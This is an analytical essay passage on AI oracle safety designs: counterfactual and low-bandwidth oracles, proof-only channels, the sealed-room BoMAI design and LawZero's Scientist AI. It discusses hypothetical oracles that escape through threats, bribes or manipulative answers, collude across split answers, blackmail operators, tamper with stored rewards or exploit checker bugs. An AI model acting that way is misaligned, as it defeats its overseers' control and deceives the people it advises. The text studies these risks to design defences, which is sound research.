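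Operators can change how they use a system much more easily than how it selects its answers. A manager can forbid staff to run code they haven't read, then check the office's records to see whether they obeyed. It is harder to find out what a system's training has selected for, even if the developers trained it only to match past data. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, many ways of answering can fit the same historical data equally well but differ on new questions. Two oracles might agree on every question in that data, though only one would change its advice to suit a reader who planned to do the opposite.

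## Can limits on the answers keep advice safe?

Even if operators can't tell what a system's training has selected for, they can control which answers it may give and which ones it is rewarded for. Several researchers have designed AI advisers around such limits. They assume that the system may be untrustworthy, and try to remove either its incentive to betray its operators or its ability to do so.

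### An oracle that would escape if it could

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, later worked on two such designs with Xavier O'Rourke. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) begins with a deliberately pessimistic model. An oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode with an ordinary reward, but at least one, *e*, eventually leads to the oracle's release, which brings the largest reward available. The output *e* might be a threat, a bribe or a useful answer with an unforeseen consequence. An oracle that is good at maximizing its reward will pick *e*.

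The model leaves out how *e* works and how hard it would be to find. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that nobody knows how capable AI will become or how easily it could manipulate people, and that a design safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also be safe with a weaker one. The second claim is reasonable for manipulation but less so for mistakes, because a weaker oracle may do harm through errors that a more intelligent one would not make.

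In this model, designers can either make *e* worthless to the oracle or take it off the list.

### Rewards only for answers that nobody reads

A laboratory could make *e* worthless by switching the oracle off and deleting every answer unread. But then nobody would learn anything, and the oracle would have no incentive to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this by earning rewards only on rare occasions when nobody reads its answer:

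1. The operators ask for a number, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle writes a forecast.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the forecast. Suppose it does so one time in a hundred.
3. If the device hides the forecast, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until the profit is known and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the laboratory switches it off. Only then do people read the forecast.

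The reward is

*R* = *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*).

*E* is the event that the device hides the answer, and *I*_E equals 1 if *E* happens and 0 otherwise. *F* is the true profit and *o* is the oracle's output. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², under which a forecast of 6 scores −4 if the profit is 8.

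The oracle's expected reward is the probability of *E* multiplied by its average score when *E* happens, since all other cases add zero. Making *E* rarer shrinks the expected reward of every forecast by the same factor, so it doesn't change which forecast is best. With the squared-error rule, the average score when *E* happens is

−Var(*F* | *E*) − (𝔼[*F* | *E*] − *o*)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the profit is. The oracle can't change this term, because nobody reads *o* when *E* happens. The second term is highest, at zero, when *o* = 𝔼[*F* | *E*], so the best answer is the expected profit given that nobody reads the forecast. An escape message earns nothing if people read it, and if the device hides it, it is a bad forecast. The oracle could still write a dangerous message by accident, but random text is very unlikely to be a working escape plan.

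*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* reaches the same conclusion with arrow diagrams. An ordinary oracle has an incentive to influence the world because arrows run from its answer to the world and on to its reward. A counterfactual oracle's reward is fixed at zero when people read the answer, which removes the arrows into the reward. When the device hides the answer, it removes the arrow from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so.

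This holds only if the system pursues the reward for the current question and nothing else. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes an oracle that instead tries to maximize its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever face. Such an oracle could use the answers people read to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions, even though those answers earn no reward. According to the essay, training could plausibly produce an oracle concerned only with the current question, but current methods can neither guarantee this nor test for it. The automatic scorer must also be secure, since an oracle that could tamper with it could score well without forecasting anything.

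### A correct forecast about the wrong world

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the first company earned 25, the next 24, and so on down to zero. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that nobody read.

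Its error on those forecasts fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts people read did not. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast, the trained network forecasts 6. People read it, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast *o* that people read comes true only if *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which gives *o* = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of forecasts people read would do best to announce 10.5, which would raise the company's profit from 6 to 10.5.

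Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who has read it knows that its premise is false. How much this matters depends on the question. A health ministry deciding whether to act may want to know how many people will catch flu if it does nothing. A drug's effect on a tumor hardly depends on whether anyone has read a forecast about it. But a founder who asks whether her startup will succeed wants to know what will happen after she and her investors have read the answer.

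Operators who knew how readers react could try to correct the forecast. In the company's case, they would replace 6 with 7.8. But if they published 7.8, the company would earn 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, so they would need to correct it again. Repeated corrections approach 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

### Choosing among forecasts that come true

Some questions have several self-confirming answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the actual probability becomes

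*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The second term is zero if *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct once people have read it. The bank will probably survive if the newspaper publishes 10% and will probably fail if it publishes 90%.

Even a proper scoring rule may not lead the AI to publish one of the three correct forecasts. One standard rule gives 1 point for a forecast that is certain and right, −1 for one that is certain and wrong, and 0.5 for a forecast of 50% whatever happens. Under this rule, the correct forecasts of 10% and 90% each earn 0.82 points on average, and the correct forecast of 60% earns 0.52. But the AI would earn the most, 0.892 points on average, by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is wrong, because it raises the actual probability of a run only to 94.6%, and it does the bank more harm than any other.

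Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. Under such a rule, only an honest report earns the best score when forecasts have no influence. When forecasts do have influence, the rule can sometimes reward a false one, even if only one forecast would confirm itself. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast's influence is limited, they could design rules that bring the best-scoring report as close as they like to a self-confirming one, but they proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

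In Heitzig's example, a startup's chance of success becomes 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 if the oracle announces that figure, so even a perfectly honest AI would have to choose among three correct forecasts. Heitzig tries to remove this choice while still letting the answer influence people. His oracle would report a set of figures built up by a fixed rule. The set starts with the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer. The oracle then adds the chance that would result if people heard that figure, and keeps adding the chances that would result from hearing each selection of figures already in the set, until nothing new appears. Readers can then act on any part of the answer, and the resulting chance of success will still be in the set.

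Heitzig's oracle would answer 6 to 10.5 in the company's case if it had to report a range and people reacted to a range no more extremely than to the figures in it. In his version of the startup story, the chance is 0.4 if the oracle declines to answer, and the set contains figures from 0.1 to 0.4 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. A variant that includes every self-confirming figure runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives the founder very little information. Both versions also require good estimates of how people would react to answers they have never received, and Heitzig leaves open how to make those estimates.

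### When a hidden answer gets replaced

Hiding a forecast removes its influence only if people don't get a similar forecast elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to put a question to another oracle when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because if the first oracle predicts that they will, it will take the second answer's influence into account. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that operators will be tempted to do it anyway, perhaps by rewording the question, because they wanted the answer.

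The essay also imagines OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. To see what could go wrong, suppose both laboratories instead forecast the profit of the company that would earn 6, and investors rely on one laboratory's forecast if the other's is hidden. When the device hides OpenAI's forecast, investors still read DeepMind's, and vice versa, so each oracle does best to forecast 4.2 plus 60% of the other's figure. Both oracles can do this only if they both forecast 10.5. The forecast is again self-confirming, even though neither oracle is rewarded for a forecast of its own that people read.

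A laboratory can forbid its staff to repeat a hidden question, but not its competitors, and its staff will be most tempted to break the rule when the question is urgent. The oracles could instead forecast a world in which no oracle exists, but nobody knows how to train them to do that, because there is no such world from which to get the correct answers.

### Questions that a machine can't score

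The automatic scorer also limits what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a counterfactual oracle can usefully forecast whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment even when the forecast is hidden. If a hospital asks about 200 compounds and the device hides 2% of the forecasts, the hospital has to test about four compounds without seeing the forecasts for them. Each test may take years, and the other 196 forecasts are not used to train the oracle. Nobody could automatically score an opinion on whether a country has organized its hospitals wisely.

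Inventions are harder still. Suppose the pharmacologist asks for the recipe for a new compound and the device hides the answer. To score the recipe, a machine would have to make and test the compound before anyone had read the recipe. The output would then be an action instead of advice. Counterfactual oracles are therefore better suited to evaluating people's existing ideas than to producing new ones.

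### Short answers from an approved list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, removes *e* from the list. It can choose only among answers that people have approved in advance. In the strictest version, it can answer only yes or no. Operators might also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that, although nobody knows what that length is.

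People read this oracle's answer before it gets its reward, so they can ask questions that no automatic system could score, such as which research project on a list deserves funding. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The funders can judge for themselves what counts as better.

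But the oracle can again earn a reward by making its answer come true. Suppose regulators approve a list of 26 banks and ask the oracle which will fail first. If they publish the answer, naming a bank may be enough to cause a run on it, even though every name on the list was harmless when they approved it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it, which excludes many questions about markets and politics.

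The oracle's reward also has to be limited to one question at a time. If the reward depended on its next ten answers together, the oracle could accept a poor score on the early ones to prepare for a later one. Ten approved answers might then together form a message that nobody would have approved. An oracle that maximizes only its reward for the current question has nothing to gain from such preparation.

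Using several oracles at once can bring the problem back. Five bits, or five yes-or-no choices, can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 messages. Suppose the operators have checked all 32 and consider them safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for half of the answer and another for the rest. Together they can send 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, none of which the operators have checked. If each message names a household cleaning product, all 32 may be safe to use alone, but some pairs give off poisonous gas when mixed. Four five-bit messages allow more than a million combinations.

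If two oracles each give half of an answer and the operators can't score either half until they have both, each oracle can instead supply half of a message that leads to the oracles' release. Two copies of the same system might settle on the same message without communicating. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding one oracle's answer, switching that oracle off, and only then asking the other. For example, engineers looking for a leak in a pipeline with 1,024 sections could ask the first oracle which block of 32 sections contains it, confirm the answer with a pressure test, and then ask the second which section in that block is leaking.

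This removes the incentive to collude, but answers can do harm together without collusion, as when separate averages revealed Maria's salary. It also works only for questions that people can divide into parts and check separately. The oracle can safely choose from a list of 1,024 designs that people have already reviewed, and its choice may be valuable. But that choice takes only ten bits, which are too few to describe a new design. One page of text contains thousands of bits, and a design for enhancing the operators would probably contain far more.

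### Answers that only a program reads

Long answers are less dangerous if only a program reads them. According to *Provably safe systems* (2023), mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling very capable AI, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and computers can check proofs with little computation. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a strict way to use proofs. People state a theorem, the AI writes a proof, and a checking program reports whether the proof is correct and then discards it. The operators receive a single bit, so any manipulative text hidden in the proof never reaches them.

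The essay extends this to every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check evidence that the answer is yes. For example, a hospital might ask whether 300 nurses can cover every shift next month without anyone working two nights in a row. The AI submits a schedule, and a program checks it and reports only that it follows the rules. The hospital learns that such a schedule exists but doesn't receive it.

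If the managers ask to see the schedule, they give the AI a wider channel. If a million schedules would follow the rules, the AI can send about 20 bits by choosing one, and it can base that choice on anything the rules leave open, such as which nurses work together. Even the strict version leaves the AI some choice, since it can withhold a proof it has found. The operators can rely on "proved", but "not proved" may mean that the theorem is false, that it is too hard, or that the AI withheld the proof. The AI would have much more influence if it also decided which theorems people should consider.

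*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* suggests building toward such oracles by combining two existing kinds of mathematical software. Computer algebra systems solve equations but have known design flaws. Theorem provers accept a statement only if every step of its proof follows from a fixed set of axioms, which makes them reliable but laborious to use. In a combined system, the prover could check the algebra system's results.

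The checker must be free of exploitable errors. A malicious program could make the kernel of Lean, a widely used theorem prover, accept any statement, including a false one, according to its release notes (Lean, 2026). The kernel is the core that checks proofs. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account on a discussion forum. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of the error. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reported a much shorter example, and the developers released a correction within an hour.

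The usual remedy is to add an independent checker, and one such checker, nanoda, did not have Lean's error. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both Lean's error and an unrelated one in nanoda. No AI can prove a falsehood, but an untrustworthy AI would only need to convince the checkers, and it wouldn't report the errors it found. More checkers would make this harder, as long as they don't share errors.

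### An operator sealed in with the system

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes limiting when the system can affect the outside world, rather than what it can write. The design, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator presses a button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining reward is zero.

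The argument that this makes the system "unambitious" has four steps:

1. The system chooses its outputs only to maximize its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, it has already received all its rewards for the episode.
4. Gaining power in the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it is trying to maximize.

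This argument does not rely on the operator's judgment. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), states that having a human in the loop "is not a safety measure". The human is there because some tasks, such as judging a research proposal, are hard to score automatically.

Cohen and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to the third step. Rewards that seem fixed are stored in a computer's memory, which someone could alter later. The system might believe that its reward is whatever number the memory finally contains. It would then have an incentive to trick the operator into starting something outside that eventually changed the number. They conclude that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behavior, because the system acts on its own model of the world rather than the designers'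 diagram.

Their solution is to make such models less likely. The system considers many possible models of its surroundings and gives lower starting weights to those that use more memory during an episode. If each extra unit of memory cuts the weight to a tenth, a model that needs three more units than another starts with a thousandth of its weight. A model that tracks how the outside world changes during an episode, and how this affects the reward, should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. If this is always true of sufficiently accurate models, then with a severe enough memory penalty, the system will almost certainly settle on a model that gives it no incentive to influence the outside world.

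That "if" is an assumption, and there is little evidence for it. Cohen and colleagues found that among programs with above-average results on a public set of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The proof also covers only the system's eventual behavior. For the period before that, they argue informally that long before the system knew enough to make elaborate plans, it would learn that an open door ends its rewards. Nobody could run the design as described, because the system would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. They offer it as a theoretical model that a practical system might one day approximate.

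The system might also blackmail the operator by threatening harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This makes the threat much less credible, but an operator who does nothing also loses the benefit of the advice.

### Harm that earns no reward

A system can harm people without gaining anything from it. Suppose the pharmacologist in the sealed room reads the recipe for a new compound, finds it convincing, gives the system full reward and opens the door. A company makes the drug, and ten years later it damages patients' hearts. The system could not have gained reward by causing this damage or by preventing it, because the episode ended before any patient took the drug.

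Cohen and colleagues accept that their system has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can recognize correctness. They don't consider this dangerous, because people who discover a faulty answer can try again. In the next episode, a team could ask for the best argument against a new proposal and become better at judging later proposals. This is a good reply when the faulty answer is a theory, but if it is a drug, trying again doesn't help patients who have already taken it.

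The source of the reward therefore affects how much a reviewer can help. In the sealed room, the system earns its reward by convincing a person, so it may learn which flaws that person overlooks. A counterfactual oracle earns its reward only when its answer matches what happened, so it gains nothing by convincing anyone. If it forecasts the drug's effect on patients' hearts after ten years, its mistakes should be no harder to spot than ordinary ones. But someone has to think of asking about hearts, and the oracle can learn from its hidden forecasts only after those ten years.

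## Can an AI be trained to have no stake in what its answers cause?

Counterfactual oracles and lists of approved answers restrain a system that may already have goals of its own. Another approach is to train a system so that it never acquires any. The main current attempt is Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the original design for Scientist AI in February 2025. It argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. The design keeps the intelligence, limits outputs to probabilities, and is meant to leave out the goals. One component generates theories that could explain the available data. Another answers questions by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to those that are short and fit the data well.

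Suppose a pharmacologist asks whether a compound will shrink a tumor. Theories with 70% of the weight give a 90% chance, and the rest give a 20% chance. The answer is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%, regardless of how the pharmacologist will react. The safety argument requires each question to have only one correct answer, because a system with several equally good answers could choose among them for their effects.

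The original paper made its case without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a partly mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to make such a system dangerous. "Disinterested" here means having no stake in the outcome.

### From a text to an answer

Ordinary language models first learn to continue text that people wrote. People write to persuade, flatter and deceive as well as to inform, so a model that imitates them may pick up those habits along with the facts. Bengio and colleagues would therefore relabel the data before training, a step they call contextualization. Most text would become a record of who stated what, and when. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, which is a true record of a false claim. Only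 direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would count as plain facts.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained on this text would tend to repeat it. A system trained on the relabelled records would learn more about the people who write such things, which needn't change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

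The system still has to judge which claims are true, although nobody has labelled most of them. During training, it must therefore consider "X is true" as a possible cause whenever it explains why someone wrote X. If 30 hospitals independently report that a drug causes rashes, the simplest explanation is that it does, whereas if they all copied the same press release, the press release explains the reports. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become central to the system's explanations, because one fact can account for many texts, but they treat this as an assumption to test. They also specify what the relabelling has to achieve but don't give a method for it.

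Developers would then train a predictor, a neural network that takes a question and returns a probability. Its target is the posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a set of starting probabilities called the prior, which favors simpler theories. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the target as the predictor that fits the data and has a short description. An answer counts as honest if it approximates this target, so honest answers can be wrong. For example, if no record suggests that an alloy turns brittle after ten winters, the honest probability that it will may be low even if it does.

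Another component, the explainer, can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the explainer may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments without making the system unsafe, as long as the predictor evaluates them neutrally.

Finally, ordinary program code that people can read and audit controls what the system releases. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing this number, the code runs a check called the guardrail. It queries the predictor for the probability of a harm on the designers' list if the user sees the number, and for the probability of the same harm if the user gets no answer. The risk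 with the answer is 30%, which is far too high, so the user receives only a symbol that means "no prediction".

Bengio and colleagues compare the risk of harm with and without an answer by using odds. If releasing the answer raised the risk from 1% to 30%, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 3:7, or about 42 times. The guardrail withholds an answer if the logarithm of this ratio, here about 3.7, reaches a threshold α. An answer that makes a rare disaster a hundred times more likely therefore counts as very risky even if the disaster remains unlikely. But the guardrail is lenient when harm is already likely, since going from 30% to 40% multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

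The comparison assumes that not answering is the safe choice. That is reasonable for questions about toxins, but a doctor who urgently needs to know whether two drugs interact may do harm without an answer. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases for separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. If each of 100 answers raises the odds of a disaster by 10%, and the increases multiply, the odds become almost 14,000 times as high. The design therefore has a separate limit, *A*_safe, on the added risk from everything the system releases. It is still an open question how to make the checks on single answers guarantee that limit.

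### Training that ignores consequences

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. A predictor with a goal could underestimate the harm from answers that served that goal, so developers need some reason to think that training won't produce such a predictor. Their main safeguard is consequence-invariance, which means that training never rewards or selects a model for what its answers cause once people use them.

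To train a system that has no stake in what its answers cause, developers must not reward it because patients recovered, users approved or profits rose. They must also avoid indirect feedback. Suppose a laboratory has two versions of a predictor that are equally accurate on its test data. It tries each in a different hospital for a month and keeps the one whose patients do better. Neither version learned anything from the patients, but the laboratory has still selected one for its consequences. That version may have been more accurate about new cases, or it may have exaggerated risks and frightened the doctors into being careful. The laboratory would keep it either way. Ten such choices in a row can select as strongly as picking the best of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions.

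Under consequence-invariance, the laboratory would have to choose between versions using measures on fixed data, such as how often events to which a version assigns a probability of 70% actually happened. This rule would be hard for a company to follow, because companies routinely keep the version of a product that their customers prefer, and here that would count as selecting for consequences.

The predictor can still forecast consequences under this rule. Operators can ask what would happen if a newspaper published a certain forecast, and training can penalize an answer that departs from what the data support. Developers may also record what happened after people used the system and train a later version on those records, so one version's answers can affect the next version's training data. No training run rewards a version for exploiting this, but if a forecast comes true because people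 believed it, the next version will still learn from the result.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Imagine relabelling the possible futures, for instance by swapping heads and tails in every later coin toss, without changing the past or the prior probability of anything. Call the swap σ, and let σ*Q* be the predictor *Q* with its questions relabelled in the same way. A training objective *J* is consequence-invariant if

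*J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*)

for every such swap. An objective that favored *Q* because its answers led to heads would fail this test, since σ*Q* would lead to tails and get a different score.

In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line. Its chance of moving right is whatever the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is correct, so a predictor could steer the marker while staying accurate. To bring it to +5, the predictor would announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right. But left and right are interchangeable here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 75% at −3 must announce 25% at +3. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5, which would require announcing 75% at both positions.

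The same predictor could still steer the marker to 0, because announcing 75% to the left of 0 and 25% to the right gives the mirror image of the same rule. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. The protection is also weaker when the possible futures can't simply be swapped, such as a patient's recovery and death when the past makes one more likely. No one can easily tell from a system's answers whether its training met the condition, so outsiders would probably have to inspect the training itself.

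### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training that never rewards harm might still produce a harmful system by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than *A*_safe, compared with a system that never answered. Their main theorem limits the chance of getting one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*_bad · *R*_shell.

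The two factors are defined using bands of predictors with nearly the same training loss, a measure of how far a predictor's answers are from the target. Developers start from a network with random settings, and some fraction of the random networks in each band are dangerous. *R*_shell is the largest such fraction in any band. *C*_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

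Suppose at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common. Then the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, this upper limit would be 100%, so it would not constrain the risk.

In each band, the dangerous fraction before training is at most *R*_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most *C*_bad, so afterward it is at most *C*_bad · *R*_shell, and the average over the bands can't be larger than that. It is harder to show that the two factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either of them in practice.

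Their case for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. For example, suppose the predictor decides which of a mental-health chatbot's replies are safe to send. To let the chatbot gradually do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, then the fraction that make all 10,000 is

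0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the argument for a small *R*_shell is much weaker if they aren't. If, for example, one predictor in a thousand fails to recognize that cutting someone off from their friends is harmful, and all 10,000 replies would do that, then this single gap leads that predictor to approve every reply. At least one predictor in a thousand is therefore dangerous. Bengio and colleagues respond that a systematic gap would generally conflict with other things the predictor has learned, and that training penalizes such contradictions. This may make the gap rarer, but it doesn't show how rare.

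The case for a small *C*_bad is that training receives no signal about which predictors are harmful, so it could favor harmful ones only by accident, though such accidents could still be common. Bengio and colleagues recognize that training might favor dangerous predictors indirectly, through ordinary features such as ability or fit to the data. For example, if training reaches accurate answers most easily through networks that plan internally, it might make dangerous predictors much more common without rewarding harm, and a rule against rewarding consequences would not prevent this.

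A simpler result in the paper's appendix doesn't require *C*_bad to be small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches its target, so the guarded system eventually becomes safe if the target is safe. But this result doesn't guarantee safety before then or show how much computing power is enough.

Both results measure danger using the target's own probabilities. If nothing in the data suggests that a drug will damage patients' hearts after ten years, a predictor that calls the drug safe may itself count as safe. The argument is also meant for harms that require many errors or very large ones, but a laboratory might make a harmful drug because of one modest mistake about one compound.

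### Who chooses among forecasts that come true?

In the earlier example of a bank run, the newspaper could publish a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, and each would prove accurate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that even a purely predictive system might in effect be free to choose among such forecasts. It proposes asking the system about a world in which its answer has no influence, similar to the approach used with a counterfactual oracle. It also proposes withholding answers that would influence the world improperly, for instance by swaying an election.

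The 2026 design makes the influence part of the question. The release code asks how likely a run would be *if* the newspaper published 10%, *if* it published 20%, and so on. A forecast *q* is self-consistent if

*q* = *Q*(run | the newspaper publishes *q*).

For the bank, only 10%, 60% and 90% satisfy this equation. Each "if" question has one correct answer, so the predictor has no choice to make. The release code selects the forecast, using a rule that people wrote and can inspect. The rule may be to select the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which here is 10%.

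A few months earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested making the choice without regard to its consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least to any particular future. For the bank, that would presumably be 60%, the forecast closest to even odds. Depositors would then face a 60% chance of a run when they could have had a 10% chance. The newer rule is better for them, but under it the system as a whole steers events. Unlike with a predictor that has a hidden goal, people chose the direction and others can check their choice.

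A written rule helps less when people disagree about which outcome is harmful. An election might have two self-consistent forecasts, each with a different winner, and a rule for choosing between them could decide the election. Withholding both forecasts seems better in that case.

Other questions have no self-consistent forecast. Suppose people avoid a bar if they expect it to be crowded. If the published chance of a crowd is 50% or more, the actual chance falls to 10%, and if the published chance is lower, the actual chance rises to 90%. Every published forecast is then wrong by at least 40 percentage points. The release code could publish 50%, the least inaccurate forecast, or publish nothing.

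The method also requires accurate answers about forecasts that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the training data include small artificial cases in which a forecast changes what happens next.

### Harm that the argument doesn't cover

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, concludes that "there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety". At most, this is true of the predictor. The whole system still gives up usefulness for safety whenever the guardrail withholds a correct answer, such as the 55% in the toxin example.

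The announcement limits the argument more carefully, to the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The paper also excludes data chosen to steer the predictor's target, questions designed to trick the system, and interacting predictors.

These exclusions cover much of the harm an adviser can do. An honest system's mistake about a drug can hurt a patient just as much as a deceptive system's. But human review would work better on a predictor without hidden goals, because training hasn't selected for mistakes that get past reviewers.

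### Gaps in the world model

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* doubted that such a system would have no awareness of its situation and no persistent goals. The commenter argued that a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that the equivalent of persistent goals could arise wherever its model of the world didn't match reality, even if it had no hidden goals and never made an inaccurate prediction.

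Self-fulfilling predictions could give AI more power even if the system making them doesn't want that outcome. Suppose the system's data don't show how governments respond to a certain kind of economic forecast, so it assumes they will let AI systems make more decisions. Its forecasts reflect that assumption. Governments read them, conclude that the change is inevitable, and prepare by handing over the decisions. The forecasts turn out to be accurate, and they have the same effect as forecasts from a system that wanted AI to have more power.

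The original paper has several safeguards relevant to this question. The system averages over many theories instead of filling a gap with one. It keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next, and operators can avoid mentioning the system in their questions. They must also avoid contradictory questions, because any probability is consistent with an impossible premise, which would leave the system free to choose its answer. Theories that contain a hidden agenda should also be longer than theories without one. Each additional bit halves a theory's starting weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

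In the 2026 design, the predictor has to model its own published forecasts to answer the "if" questions, so the design no longer depends on preventing self-modelling. It accommodates the commenter's point about self-modelling but assumes that self-modelling need not lead to goals. A predictor that models its own influence still has no reason to use that influence if training never rewarded it for doing so.

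The point about gaps is harder to answer. When the data don't settle a question, the average over theories depends heavily on the prior, so whoever sets the prior affects how the system fills the gap. Bengio and colleagues say their symmetry condition provides neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even, and they list a neutral prior among their main assumptions. Their design therefore moves some of the freedom to fill gaps from the predictor to the people who choose the prior and the data. Outsiders can inspect those choices more easily than a network's internal settings, but they may find it hard to tell whether a prior over every possible theory of the world is neutral.

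A network may also contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that a system of this kind may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper claims only a partial solution to ELK. It argues that a planner hidden in the network would have to either show up in the explanations or make a coordinated set of errors, and that predictors with such errors are rare. The argument against the second possibility depends on the same unproven claim as the theorem.

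### Turning the predictor into an agent

People could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. To prevent this, the original paper proposes that another copy of the system block dangerous questions and answers. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that it might be enough, for a public version to be safe, to limit users to factual questions and bar questions about the behavior of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make a drug.

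Someone could probably get around both rules. Suppose a user writes 1,000 business plans and asks the predictor about each, "If I carry out this plan, will my company dominate its market?" The user follows the plan with the highest probability, adds the results to the next set of questions, and repeats the process. Every question is factual, and none is about what an agent would do. The predictor and the user's list together act as an agent that seeks market power, even though the predictor only returns numbers.

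This kind of search can also make the predictor's unintended errors dangerous. If all 1,000 plans are harmful and the guardrail blocks 99% of them, about ten still get through, and a person or AI agent who keeps submitting plans will find them. The errors don't have to be coordinated, because the search finds whichever ones let harmful plans through. The safety bound doesn't protect against this, since it covers only harm that originates in the predictor. This matters especially for LawZero's plan to use Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI systems, because a capable agent could propose a great many actions.

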